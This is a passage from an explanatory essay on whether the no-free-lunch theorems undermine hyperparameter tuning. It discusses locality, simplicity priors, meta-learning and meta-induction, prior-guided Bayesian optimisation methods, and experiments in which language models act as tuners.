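The digit network has this property. Its five learning rates scored 62, 91, 96, 94 and 10 per cent. The scores of neighbouring rates differ by 29, 5, 2 and 84 points, an average of 30, while the average over all ten pairs is 40.8. If we swap the scores of the learning rates 0.01 and 1, the row becomes 62, 91, 10, 94, 96. The same five scores still give an average of 40.8 over all pairs, but neighbours now differ by 49 points on average, so the new function lacks locality.

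Some rearrangement always has this effect. In a random arrangement, the scores of two neighbours are a random pair, so averaged over all arrangements, neighbours' scores differ by exactly as much as those of random pairs. If neighbours' scores are closer than this average in one arrangement, they must be further apart than it in another. A set in which every function has locality therefore cannot contain every rearrangement of its members.

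Anyone who uses this argument has to show that all the problems of interest have locality, or that the ones they checked are representative. They also have to decide which points count as neighbours. Learning rates have a natural order, but listing them in a scrambled order could destroy the locality of the digit network's scores. McDermott assumes a natural choice of neighbours and suggests that unnatural ones would take longer to describe.

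### A proof for MAX-2-SAT

For some kinds of problem, there is a proof that the set is not closed. McDermott gives one for MAX-2-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. A small version has three variables, p, q and r, each true (1) or false (0). A problem is a list of clauses such as "p or q" or "p or not r", and the score of an assignment is the number of clauses it makes true. The table shows the scores for the problem whose only clause is "p or q", followed by a rearrangement of those scores.

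| Values of p, q, r | Score for "p or q" | Rearranged scores |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 |

No MAX-2-SAT problem on three variables has the rearranged scores:

1. The score at 000 is 0. Any clause containing a "not" would hold there, so the problem has no such clause.
2. The score at 111 is 1. Every clause without a "not" holds there, so the problem has exactly one clause.
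3. That clause must be "p or q", "p or r" or "q or r". Each of these fails at 000 and at one assignment with a single true variable. The rearranged table needs a clause that fails at 011, where two variables are true.

The set of MAX-2-SAT problems on three variables is therefore not closed. McDermott gives similar arguments for the travelling salesman problem and for fitting formulas to data. These proofs show that the theorem does not imply that all methods perform equally well on such problems, but not which method is better or by how much.

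### Simplicity as the shared property

Locality concerns neighbours in a search space. A more ambitious proposal is that real problems are simple, in a sense that applies to any kind of data. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) compares a string of one million 1s, which a few words describe completely, with the results of a million coin tosses, which would probably take about a million bits to describe.

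There are few short programs, so there are few simple objects. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) show in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that at most one string in 512 has a description ten or more bits shorter than itself. Almost all the labellings in a uniform average therefore have no pattern to learn.

The alternative, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s, is a prior under which each extra bit needed to describe an object roughly halves its probability. Lattimore and Hutter prove that under a prior of this kind, when there are two possible labels, some learning algorithm has an average error below 1/2 on inputs outside the training set.

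1. If every label so far is 1, the learner guesses 1 for the other ten inputs. Otherwise it gives all ten the same label, choosing the one with the lower average error over those remaining cases.
2. In the remaining cases its average error is at most 1/2, because the errors of the two possible guesses add up to 1.
3. The labelling "1 everywhere" has a short description however many inputs there are, so its probability never falls below some fixed level. A labelling with 1 on all the seen inputs and a 0 among the last ten has to specify where the exceptions are. The probability of these labellings shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows.
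4. With enough inputs, the gain on "1 everywhere" outweighs the losses on the exceptions, and the overall average falls below 1/2.

The authors call this result "extremely weak", since the whole advantage may come from one constant labelling. They also study a learner that picks the simplest labelling consistent with its data, and prove that it makes few errors when the true labelling is simple and the training examples are well spread. In their example, the inputs are the 16 strings of four binary digits, and the label is the first digit. A learner that sees only the eight strings starting with 0 will probably conclude that every label is 0 and so get the other eight wrong. With randomly chosen examples, it would very likely find the rule. The learner measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute exactly, so nobody can run it, though compression software gives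 a rough substitute.

### How simple real data and networks are

To test whether real data are simple, Goldblum and colleagues compressed them. A collection of Amazon reviews compressed to 393.2 megabytes and a collection of recorded speech to 8.36 gigabytes, including the decompression program. When the data were randomly shuffled first, the compressed sizes were 836.7 megabytes and 9.69 gigabytes. The original order therefore made the compressed text 53 per cent smaller but the compressed speech only 14 per cent smaller, although a better compressor might reduce the sizes further.

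Reviews and recordings are inputs, but the theorem for learning averages over labels. The researchers therefore also used trained networks to compress the labels of several tabular and image datasets. For most of the datasets, the compressed labels took up far less space than random labels would.

Another experiment tested whether a network built for one kind of data favours simple labels on other kinds. Convolutional networks exploit the fact that nearby pixels in a photograph are related. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into small images with one pixel per column, so that adjacent pixels had no special relation. The networks still predicted well. A guarantee based only on their training error and compressed size accounted for most of their accuracy, which suggests that they succeeded because of a general preference for simple rules.

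The evidence on language models is more mixed. GPT-3 gave number sequences exponentially lower probability as the formulas behind them grew longer. But GPT-3 had already trained on a vast amount of text, so this may be something it learned. To separate the two, the researchers generated 100,000 sequences of 100 binary symbols from each of several versions of GPT-2, an earlier model, and measured each sequence by the shortest pattern that produces it when repeated:

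| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 98.36 |
| GPT-2 (smallest), untrained | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 (smallest), trained | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 (largest), trained | 46.34 |

The difference between random sequences and the untrained network's is statistically beyond doubt because there are so many samples, but it is only about a third of a symbol. Untrained networks strongly favoured the simplest sequences when these were ten symbols long, but almost all of the preference on the longer sequences came from training. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge they cannot be sure their findings hold for all datasets and models.

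### A soft preference for simple rules

If real data are mostly simple but sometimes not, a learning method should be able to represent complicated rules but use them only when simpler ones don't fit the data. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls this a soft inductive bias, as opposed to a hard one, which would exclude the complicated rules altogether.

Wilson's running example is fitting a curve to points. The curve is a polynomial, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² and so on, and its highest power is a hyperparameter. A polynomial with a low highest power cannot follow a complicated curve, and one with a high highest power tends to fit the noise when there are few points. Wilson keeps the high power but adds a penalty of γʲwⱼ² for each coefficient wⱼ, where γ is greater than 1. If γ is 2, a coefficient of 1 adds a penalty of 2 on x but 32,768 on x¹⁵, so the method uses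 x¹⁵ only if it greatly improves the fit. On three test curves, a penalised polynomial of degree 15 did at least as well as unpenalised polynomials of degree 2 and degree 15, whatever the number of training points.

Wilson also gives a bound that explains why a large range of rules need not be harmful. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of a rule h on new data is at most

training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

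where n is the number of training examples and P(h) is the prior probability of the rule. If a rule compresses to C bits, P(h) can be about 2⁻ᶜ. Suppose the digit network, trained on 8,000 images, compresses to 500 bits. With δ at 5 per cent, its error on new images is then at most about 15 percentage points above its training error. A network that had memorised random labels for the same images would need about 26,600 bits, and the bound would exceed 100 per cent. Only the complexity of the chosen rule matters, not the number of rules the network could represent.

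The bound holds whether or not the world is simple, but it is useful only if some simple rule fits the training data well, which the mathematics does not guarantee. Ebtekar and colleagues make this objection to soft preferences in general. A method that can represent everything will not underfit, but it may overfit unless its preference suits the problem.

Goldblum and colleagues, who include Wilson, tried the idea on image recognition. They combined a small network, GoogLeNet, with a large one, ViT, and added a penalty for relying on the large one. The accuracies on two collections of small pictures (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and a much bigger collection (ImageNet) were:

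| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| ViT | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Both, with a preference for GoogLeNet | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |

The combination matched the better network on two collections and scored three points below it on the third. This is good evidence that one learner can serve both small and large datasets, but weaker evidence about training settings, because the researchers trained the CIFAR networks but downloaded the ImageNet ones already trained.

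### Simple functions that defeat a method

Simplicity helps less in search than in learning. Suppose a tuner has 100 learning rates to choose from, and the scores rise steadily to a peak at the 50th rate, then fall. A hill climber starts at a random rate, then repeatedly tries a neighbour of the best-scoring rate that still has an untried one. It reaches the peak in about 26 trials on average, compared with 50.5 for random search.

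Swapping the highest and lowest scores gives a function that takes only a few more words to describe. The hill climber still heads for the middle, but now it finds the worst score there and needs about 75 trials on average to reach the best one at the edge. Random search still takes 50.5. Stefan Droste, Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener proved a general version of this result in 2002, the "almost no free lunch" theorem. As McDermott reports it, for every function on which a method beats random search, there is another of similar complexity on which the method does worse than random search.

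McDermott accepts that limited complexity is therefore not enough to avoid the theorems' practical consequences, but he is reassured by how contrived such functions look. Locality does not exclude them either, because the swap changes only three of the 99 differences between neighbouring rates. If the scores run from 0 to 100, neighbours still differ by about 5 points on average, compared with about 33 for random pairs. Someone who expects the hill climber to do well has to assume that real problems rarely contain such traps, which is plausible but does not follow from simplicity and locality.

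Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, studied how much a tuner could gain by assuming only that simpler functions are more likely. Under a prior that favours short programs, some search methods need fewer trials than others, on average, to find the maximum. But under weak assumptions, no method that a computer can run does much better than random search. A function with a short description can still be hard to search. For example, "only setting number 4,817 out of 10,000 works" is a short description, but a tuner that does not know the number needs about 5,000 trials on average.

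### Simple in which language?

Wolpert's reply to the whole approach is that a simplicity prior is still an assumption. He argues that going from evidence to predictions requires a probability distribution over possible universes, and that nobody can justify one without relying on experience. Lattimore and Hutter concede that simplicity is a bias, but call it a universal one because it favours no particular kind of structure.

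Whether a simplicity prior is universal depends on the language of the descriptions. Programs in one general-purpose programming language can be run in any other by adding a translation program of fixed length, so an object's complexity differs between two languages by at most a constant. That constant may hardly matter for a string of a billion digits, but it can matter more than anything else for a short table of scores. For example, if three learning rates can each work or fail, there are eight possible functions. Someone could design a language in which 010, the function on which only the middle rate works, has the shortest description, and a simplicity prior would then favour it. Ebtekar and colleagues note that even Solomonoff's priors can take any form on strings of a fixed length.

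Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Solomonoff Induction* that every method of prediction prefers what is simple in some language, so the advice to prefer simplicity excludes nothing until somebody specifies the language. An ideal predictor that covers every computable pattern can be defined mathematically, but no computer can run it, and any predictor that a computer can run fails on some computable pattern. He accepts that neural networks may well have a bias that matches much real data, but thinks it more useful to ask which data the bias does and doesn't suit than to treat it as an approximation to a universal ideal.

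Ebtekar and colleagues (September 2026) share part of this worry. They ask Goldblum and colleagues what low complexity is relative to, and answer that it is relative to everything the learner already has access to. For example, the text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with an internet connection can obtain it with a short web address. They define an ideal predictor that favours short programs with access to all such information. They prove that a rival can do substantially better only if its code contains information about the data that the ideal predictor lacks, such as next year's sports results.

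This removes much of the arbitrariness, since any language the learner could use is already part of what it has access to. But the guarantee is only that no realistic alternative would be much better than the ideal predictor. The ideal predictor may still be inaccurate, and no real computer could run it either. For someone choosing a learning rate, the accessible information would include published defaults and records of earlier tuning runs, which are much more specific than a general preference for simplicity.

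### The anthropic argument

McDermott tries to answer Wolpert's demand for a justification without relying on past success. He appeals to the anthropic principle, which says that the universe must allow observers, since otherwise nobody would be here to observe it. Every organism depends on regularities in its surroundings, and so does evolution, because small changes to the genes of a successful organism must produce organisms that are better, on average, than random ones. Wolpert's two professors could not have evolved in a universe without structure. McDermott concludes that we may assume structure in the problems we care about without defending the assumption each time.

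Our existence shows only that the universe has been regular enough for life so far. A follower of Hume can ask why that regularity should continue, or why it should extend to a new tuning problem. If the answer is that regularities usually continue, the argument is circular.

In a toy model of evolution from Ebtekar and colleagues, each creature in an infinite population carries a fixed function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same range. Every day the environment presents a number, and only creatures that return the same number survive. After the numbers 4, 8 and 11 have come up, every survivor has given three correct answers. If the original population contained every possible function in equal proportions, only one survivor in 19 passes the next new test, the rate expected by chance. Although the environment follows a simple rule throughout, the survivors' record predicts future success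 only if the original population already favoured simple functions.

McDermott could reply that everybody needs a starting assumption, and that he offers the principle as one. Few people would reject it, but he claims only that researchers who accept it can expect well-known methods to beat random search on average over the problems they care about. He says that anyone who claims good results will carry over to new problems must still support that claim separately.

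### From a general method to a particular setting

General structure can justify a way of searching without favouring any one setting. With the three learning rates a, b and c, for example, the belief that the middle rate always agrees with at least one neighbour gives a tuner a reason to try a and then c rather than a and then b. But each rate works on three of the six equally likely functions that remain, so someone who has to choose a single default has no reason to prefer any one rate.

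A soft preference can reduce the number of choices that depend on the data. In their curve-fitting experiments, Goldblum and colleagues could use one high-degree polynomial for every number of training points instead of choosing a new degree as the data grew. The hyperparameter was then the strength of the penalty, which they set to 0.01 for two of their three test curves and to 0.001 for the third.

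They also do not think simplicity is enough to choose a model. They propose cross-validation, and calculate that 20,000 validation examples would be enough to choose reliably even among 100 million models. They acknowledge that trying that many models is impractical. A practitioner who can do only five training runs, or none, needs to know roughly where good learning rates lie for similar networks, and neither locality nor simplicity provides that information.

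## The view that earlier tasks can supply the missing assumptions

Records of earlier tuning runs show where good learning rates tend to lie, and meta-learning uses such records to choose or shape the method for a new task. Christophe Giraud-Carrier and Foster Provost defended meta-learning against the no-free-lunch theorems in a 2005 workshop paper, *Toward a Justification of Meta-learning*. They agreed with Wolpert that cross-validation cannot produce a general-purpose learning algorithm, but thought that meta-learning could, given assumptions that everyone in the field already makes.

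### From the weak assumption to the strong one

Giraud-Carrier and Provost distinguish two assumptions. The *weak assumption of machine learning* is that the process that presents us with problems makes some more likely than others. The *strong assumption* is that we know the distribution of problems, explicitly or implicitly, at least well enough for the knowledge to be useful. The weak assumption is hard to doubt but, as Wolpert and Macready point out, it favours no particular method. The strong assumption does favour some methods, but it requires knowledge of the distribution, which Giraud-Carrier and Provost propose to get from problems that people have already solved.

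Suppose a laboratory has tried all three learning rates a, b and c on 60 earlier tasks. The functions 010 and 101 never occurred, and the other six occurred ten times each. These frequencies match the prior of the user who expected the middle rate to agree with a neighbour. The prior now comes from records instead of intuition, but trying a and then c is still the best use of two trials and succeeds with probability 5/6.

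Earlier tasks can supply the missing assumptions only if the new task resembles them. In *Asymptotic Analysis of Meta-learning as a Recommendation Problem*, Liu and Guyon (2021) make this condition precise by assuming that all tasks, old and new, are independent draws from one "meta-distribution". They then ask when a method that recommends algorithms can "defeat" the no-free-lunch theorem. Their analysis covers the limiting case in which the recommender knows the meta-distribution perfectly.

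With finitely many earlier tasks, we can reuse the bound for empirical risk minimisation, with tasks in place of training examples. If someone picks the best of 100 settings by average score on n earlier tasks, its expected score on a new task is at most √(ln 100 / 2n) below that of the best single setting. The bound is 21 percentage points for 50 earlier tasks and 4.8 points for 1,000. It does not depend on the size of each task, so a laboratory with millions of images but only five tasks gets only a weak guarantee.

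### The theorem one level up

Wolpert considers the same plan for search methods. One could run several methods on randomly chosen real problems and use the results to train a learning algorithm that predicts how the methods will compare on a new problem. The hope would be for a formal assurance that one method is the right choice. But the predictor is a learning algorithm, so the theorem for learning applies to it, as it did to the two forecasters who bet on Professor Smith and Professor Jones.

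If every way of continuing the laboratory's records counts equally, the first 60 tasks carry no information about the 61st, and trying a and then c is no better than trying a and then b.

Moving from the weak assumption to the strong one therefore requires a further assumption, that new tasks come from the same source as old ones. Giraud-Carrier and Provost can fairly reply that everybody who learns from experience assumes something like this. It is also less demanding than an assumption about which learning rates are good, since those can be learned from the records. But it can fail in ordinary ways. A laboratory that switches to a different training algorithm may find that the best learning rate has changed on every task, which it could not have predicted from its old records.

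### Meta-induction

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has tried to justify learning from track records without assuming anything about where new cases come from. In his setting, several methods predict the next event in each round. A *meta-inductive* forecaster sees their predictions and predicts a weighted average of them, giving more weight to the methods that have done best so far.

A theorem guarantees that this forecaster does nearly as well as the best of the methods. Suppose the loss in each round lies between 0 and 1, and the loss of an averaged prediction never exceeds the average of the individual predictions' losses. With K methods and a known number of rounds n, one standard version of the weighting has an average loss at most √(ln K / 2n) above that of the best method. For five methods and 1,000 rounds, the gap is at most about 0.028. The formula is the same as the one for empirical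 risk minimisation, but that bound requires examples drawn independently from one source, whereas this one holds for every sequence of events, even one chosen by an adversary.

Schurz builds a two-step justification of induction on this theorem. First, the theorem gives us a reason to follow the methods with the best records, whatever the world is like. Second, inductive methods have had the best records so far, so we have a reason to use them now.

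The guarantee seems to conflict with the theorem for learning, a problem Schurz discusses in *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-induction* (2022). The two are compatible because the guarantee is only relative, like the two-point guarantee for the digit networks. If all sequences of 0s and 1s are equally likely, the meta-inductive forecaster still comes close to the best of the methods it draws on, but all of those methods are useless.

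Wolpert replied in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021), published in a philosophy journal in 2023. He accepts the guarantee but does not think it solves Hume's problem. The no-free-lunch theorems compare the expected performance of different methods, but do not cover how the methods' errors are correlated. Wolpert describes many "free lunches" that come from such correlations, and counts meta-induction as one. Another of his examples is Parrondo's paradox, in which a player loses on average at each of two games but wins by alternating between them in a certain order.

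Wolpert also objects to a prior that he thinks Schurz favours, under which every *frequency* of 1s is equally likely. After three 1s in a row, this prior gives a probability of 4/5 that the next digit is 1, whereas a prior that treats all sequences as equally likely gives 1/2. Wolpert argues that results in statistical physics contradict the first prior. Schurz (2023) replies in *Meta induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* that he never tied meta-induction to that prior, and that its justification works even under the second, which he calls "induction-hostile". He is right that meta-induction's guarantee needs no prior, but its value still depends on whether the candidates include a good method.

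The weighting is also hard to apply to tuning, because it requires knowing how every method would have done in every round. Someone who trains a network at one learning rate does not find out how well it would have done at other rates. Versions of the guarantee exist for this situation, but the gap then grows roughly with the square root of the number of methods, rather than the square root of its logarithm.

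### How experience enters a search

Suppose the best learning rates on three earlier tasks were 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03. The simplest way to use this experience is to search between 0.003 and 0.03 instead of between 0.0001 and 1. On a logarithmic scale, where each factor of ten counts the same, the new range is a quarter of the old one. If the good rates for the new task fill an eighth of the old range and lie inside the new one, a random trial finds one with probability 1/2 instead of 1/8. After five trials, the chance of success is 97 per cent instead of 49. But if the good rates lie outside the new range, the tuner never finds them.

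A *warm start* is less drastic. It usually works like this:

1. Describe each earlier dataset by a few numbers, such as how many examples, features and classes it has.
2. Find the earlier datasets whose descriptions are most like that of the new one.
3. Try the settings that won on those datasets first.
4. Carry on with an ordinary tuner, which uses these first results along with its own.

In 2015, the tuning system auto-sklearn popularized warm starts, which use experience from earlier tasks to choose the first few trials. A bad warm start wastes only those trials, because the tuner can then search anywhere. But as Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato (2026) point out in *HapBO*, the experience shapes only those trials, and the tuner may discard it too early.

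Experience from earlier tasks can guide the search for longer if it is built into the *surrogate model*, the quick-to-compute statistical prediction of scores that Bayesian optimisation uses to choose its next trial. Normally the surrogate starts from nothing on each new task. In 2018, Feurer, Letham and Bakshy proposed keeping one surrogate for each earlier task and weighting them by how well each ranks the settings already tried on the new task. Suppose surrogate P predicts scores of 90 per cent at a learning rate of 0.001 and 95 per cent at 0.01, while surrogate Q predicts 96 and 92. On the new, harder task, the two rates score 70 and 81. Both surrogates' predictions are far too high, but P ranks the rates correctly, so the tuner gives P more weight in choosing the next trial. The method compares rankings because scores on different datasets can differ in level even when the same settings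 are good.

These techniques need numerical records. Someone who has tuned many networks may have only a rough belief about where the best setting lies. They can express this belief as a *prior over the optimum*, a probability distribution that is highest where they expect the best setting to be.

### How πBO weights a belief

Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues (2022) introduced a simple way of using such a prior in *πBO*. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation gives each candidate setting x a value α(x). A common choice is the expected improvement, the average amount by which the surrogate expects x to beat the best score so far. πBO instead picks the candidate with the highest value of

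α(x) × π(x)^(β/n)

Here π(x) is the density of the user's prior at x, and β is a positive number that expresses the user's confidence in it. The trial number n starts counting after a few initial settings, which πBO draws from the prior. Hvarfner and colleagues set β to a tenth of the planned number of trials, so it is 10 for a search of 100 trials. If the user's prior is four times as high at a rate of 0.01 as at 0.5, the preference for 0.01 counts as follows:

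| Trial | Exponent β/n | Weight of a 4-to-1 preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,048,576 to 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 16 to 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.15 to 1 |

Suppose the expected improvement at 0.5 remains five times that at 0.01. πBO ranks 0.01 higher through trial 8, when the prior still weights it over 0.5 by 5.7 to 1. From trial 9, when that ratio has fallen to 4.7 to 1, πBO ranks 0.5 higher. The prior therefore outweighs the evidence in the early trials, but not once more evidence has accumulated.

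Hvarfner and colleagues prove that the prior cannot hurt in the long run. They measure loss by how far the best setting found falls short of the true optimum, on the worst function in a class of smooth functions. At trial n, the loss of πBO is at most (max π / min π)^(β/n) times that of ordinary Bayesian optimisation, and this factor shrinks towards 1 as n grows. If the prior's largest value is at most 4 times its smallest and β is 10, the factor is at most 1.15 at trial 100.

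However, the guarantee is useless for a confident prior at any realistic number of trials. If the prior is a bell curve with a standard deviation of one per cent of the search range, its peak is at least e¹²⁵⁰ times as high as its lowest point in the range. The factor at trial 100 is therefore still e¹²⁵, a number with 55 digits. Only experiments can show whether πBO recovers from such a prior in time to be useful.

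HapBO limits the damage in a different way. It multiplies the value of each candidate by

(1 − t) + t × π(x)

where π(x) runs from 0 to 1 and t is the degree of trust in the prior, at most 0.9. The multiplier therefore lies between 0.1 and 1, and no belief can ever count more than ten to one. Unlike in πBO, the weight does not fade, so a belief counts as much at trial 100 as at trial 1.

### Gains under good priors

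In two experiments with neural networks, Hvarfner and colleagues centred the prior for each hyperparameter on the published default, with a standard deviation of a quarter of the range. On one task, finding the outlines of nerve cells in microscope images, πBO reached a given accuracy 2.5 times as fast as ordinary Bayesian optimisation. On ImageNette, a small image-recognition task, πBO did better by its fourth trial than ordinary Bayesian optimisation did by its fiftieth, a speed-up of 12.5 times. The defaults came from earlier tuning by the people who wrote the training code, so πBO reused work that ordinary Bayesian optimisation had to repeat. The speed-ups are real for anyone who has such defaults, but they don't include the work of finding them.

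Even with twelve and a half times fewer trials, a search takes a long time when each trial trains a large network. Many tuners therefore also use short training runs to eliminate bad settings. *Successive halving* might train 27 settings for three passes through the data, the best nine for nine passes, the best three for 27, and only the best one for the full 81. Its name comes from the version that drops half the settings each time. Hyperband runs this procedure several times with different starting lengths, in case the shortest runs are misleading.

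Mallik, Hvarfner and colleagues (2023) added priors to HyperBand in *PriorBand*. They first tried drawing half the settings from the prior and half at random. This was fairly safe whatever the quality of the prior, but never competitive with the better of using only the prior or only random draws. PriorBand instead adjusts the mixture to the length of the training run. It draws equally from both sources for the shortest runs, and the ratio of prior to random draws triples with each step up in length, to 3 to 1, then 9 to 1. Once at least one full training run has finished and the tuner has used up its first round of halving, PriorBand also tries small changes to the best setting so far. It divides the prior's share between these changes and draws from the prior, according to which better predicts where the top settings have been.

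The tests covered 12 benchmarks, including language modelling and translation, with a budget of about 12 full training runs. With good priors, PriorBand was at least as good as HyperBand on every benchmark throughout the search.

A prior can also save work by ending a search early. Hennig, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Reduced Sample Cost in Prior-Guided Hyperparameter Optimization*, start successive halving with a belief about the final score of each of 256 settings. Their tuner stops as soon as this belief and the results so far single out a setting that is probably close to the best. On artificial learning curves, the most informative prior, which ranks the settings, cut the number of evaluations from 1,150 to 256, a saving of nearly 80 per cent. That is one evaluation per setting, so the tuner's choice depended mostly on the prior. On LCBench, a collection of real tuning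 results for neural networks, the saving was about 35 per cent, with almost the same final quality.

### The cost of a wrong prior

A prior that speeds up some searches must slow down others, and researchers measure the slowdown by testing deliberately wrong priors. To test their method, πBO, Hvarfner and colleagues placed a narrow bell-curve prior on the worst known region of the search space. πBO fell behind at first, but by the end of 100 trials it had done about as well as a version of Bayesian optimisation without a continuing prior. A higher β, which gives the prior more weight, improved results with good priors but slowed recovery from bad ones.

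Mallik and colleagues centred their bad prior on the worst of 50,000 random settings. With this prior, PriorBand started behind HyperBand but caught up within the budget of about 12 full training runs. A version that switches to Bayesian optimisation after ten runs was already ahead of its competitors after six, because it ran trials near the best setting found so far. Users who can do only two or three training runs don't have that much time to recover from a bad prior.

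Another defence is to test a prior before using it. *Dynamic Priors in Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization* (Fehring, Wever and colleagues, 2025) describes DynaBO, which does this and lets a user add new priors while the search is running. For each prior, it draws some settings from that prior and others from around the best setting so far, and uses the surrogate to compare how promising the two groups look. If the prior's group looks worse by more than a set threshold, DynaBO rejects the prior.

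Deceptive priors slowed both πBO and DynaBO, but the test reduced the harm on every benchmark except one, a language-modelling task where it often failed to recognise these priors. In a longer comparison with 500 trials, both tuners recovered without the test when the surrogate was a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings have similar scores. With random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, recovery required the test. The test sometimes rejects good priors, however. On two tasks πBO stayed ahead of DynaBO until the user supplied a second prior, because DynaBO had been too cautious about the first. The test also depends on the surrogate, which has its own assumptions.

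Hennig and colleagues give the most reassuring result. A misleading prior can make their tuner stop later, but the tuner never exceeds the budget of ordinary successive halving. When they reversed the ranking of the settings, the tuner used about the normal budget and found settings about as good as usual.

Most of the priors in these experiments are artificial, because the researchers usually knew where the best and worst settings were and placed the priors accordingly. Fehring and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own work and in the related literature. The experiments are good evidence of what a tuner gains or loses from a prior of a given quality, but they provide much less evidence of how good people's priors from earlier tasks would be. Few experts would recommend the worst of 50,000 settings or be able to place a bell curve as precisely as the best priors in the πBO experiments,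 which lay within a few per cent of the optimum.

### Language models as a source of priors

Large language models are trained on many papers, manuals and programs that mention hyperparameters, so they may be able to supply experience from earlier tasks to someone who has none. HapBO queries a language model once, before the search begins. The model generates statements in a restricted vocabulary, for example that a certain range is promising or that two hyperparameters interact, and an ordinary program converts them into the prior π.

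Giroux and colleagues tested HapBO on 40 tuning tasks with five kinds of learning method. The figures below are averages of how far the best setting found fell short of the optimum, in terms of validation error:

| Learning method | HapBO | Bayesian optimisation without a prior |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.0022 | 0.0020 |
| Random forest | 0.0015 | 0.0243 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
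| Neural network | 0.0052 | 0.0119 |
| Support vector machine | 0.0021 | 0.0059 |
| Average | 0.0026 | 0.0092 |

The average improvement is large, but about two thirds of it comes from random forests, and for two of the five methods the prior made no useful difference. Giroux and colleagues also checked whether the language model had memorised the answers to the public benchmarks. The model's direct guesses achieved only 48 to 68 per cent of the possible improvement, and HapBO also did best on a new benchmark that no model could have seen. When the prior was centred on the worst setting, HapBO did badly at first and then largely recovered. Giroux and colleagues concede that a misleading prior can make HapBO perform worse than ordinary Bayesian optimisation when the budget is small.

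The quality of the prior depends on the information the language model has. In another test, which involved choosing where to stimulate a rat's motor cortex to move a given muscle, a prior drawn from the language model alone did not help. When a human expert added one informative sentence, HapBO matched the final result of ordinary Bayesian optimisation in less than half as many trials.

### Language models as tuners

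Other systems let a language model run the search itself. The model reads the results so far, proposes a setting, sees its score and proposes another. Developers of such systems often report that they find good settings within very few trials. Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026) examined this in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, using eight datasets in table form and five random splits of each. Average cross-validation accuracies after a given number of trials, in per cent, were:

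| Trials | 1 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 88.7 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.1 | – |
| Random search | 83.7 | 87.1 | 88.2 | 89.2 | 90.0 |
| TPE (a form of Bayesian optimisation) | 86.7 | 87.7 | 88.7 | 89.5 | 90.1 |

The language model's apparent lead of two to five points on the first trial comes from a fixed default, which the program, like earlier systems of this kind, tries before it queries the model. The 88.7 per cent is the score of that default. The model's own proposals added 0.40 points over the next eleven trials, and nothing on held-out test data. When Rodrigues and colleagues started random search from the same default, the language model was 0.20 points ahead after two trials, level after five and 0.37 points behind after twelve. In this experiment, the useful experience from earlier tasks was in the default.

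On one dataset, where the task is to recognise types of vehicle, the language model did worse than random search because it stayed close to its initial assumptions. After forty trials it scored 73.3 per cent on the test data, about the same as the default settings, while random search reached 82.4 per cent.

HapBO's results come from comparisons in which every search began at a random setting, so they do not show how much of the gain a sensible default would have brought without a language model.

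Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared nine tuners in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* The task was to tune 14 hyperparameters of a small language model with about 50 million weights. Each tuner had 24 hours on one processor, three times over, and started from the same default, which scored about 0.991. The score is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode a byte of unseen text, so lower is better. Settings that need too much memory crash and waste a trial. The table gives some of the results:

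| Tuner | Average best score | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |
| Centaur, with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, editing the code | 0.9770 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, editing the code | 0.9814 | 12% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, choosing the 14 values | 0.9904 | 1% |

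The language model that chose values for the 14 hyperparameters hardly improved on the default. It kept to a narrow region from early on, much as the model did on the vehicle data. Models did better when they could rewrite the training program, and here the stronger model had a clear advantage. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that language models on their own do not beat the best classical tuners, even with the strongest models then available. For Claude Opus 4.6, that conclusion rests on a difference of 0.0002 from TPE, and the results of each varied about ten times as much between runs. Calling this a tie would be safer, and a stronger model might well beat TPE.

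The best tuner in the comparison was Centaur, a hybrid of a language model and a classical method called CMA-ES. CMA-ES draws new settings from a bell-shaped distribution, which it shifts and reshapes after each round of results. On 30 per cent of trials, Centaur shows this distribution to the language model and lets it replace the proposed setting, which it nearly always does. CMA-ES then learns from all the results, including those from the language model's settings. Centaur scored 0.9766 even with a very small language model of 0.8 billion weights. That score, Centaur's score with Qwen3.5-27B and TPE's score differ too little to mean much after three runs on one task, but Centaur's lead with Claude Opus 4.6 is more convincing. The design uses the language model to add what people have learned from other networks to the results CMA-ES has gathered on the present one.

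## Are real tuning problems alike?

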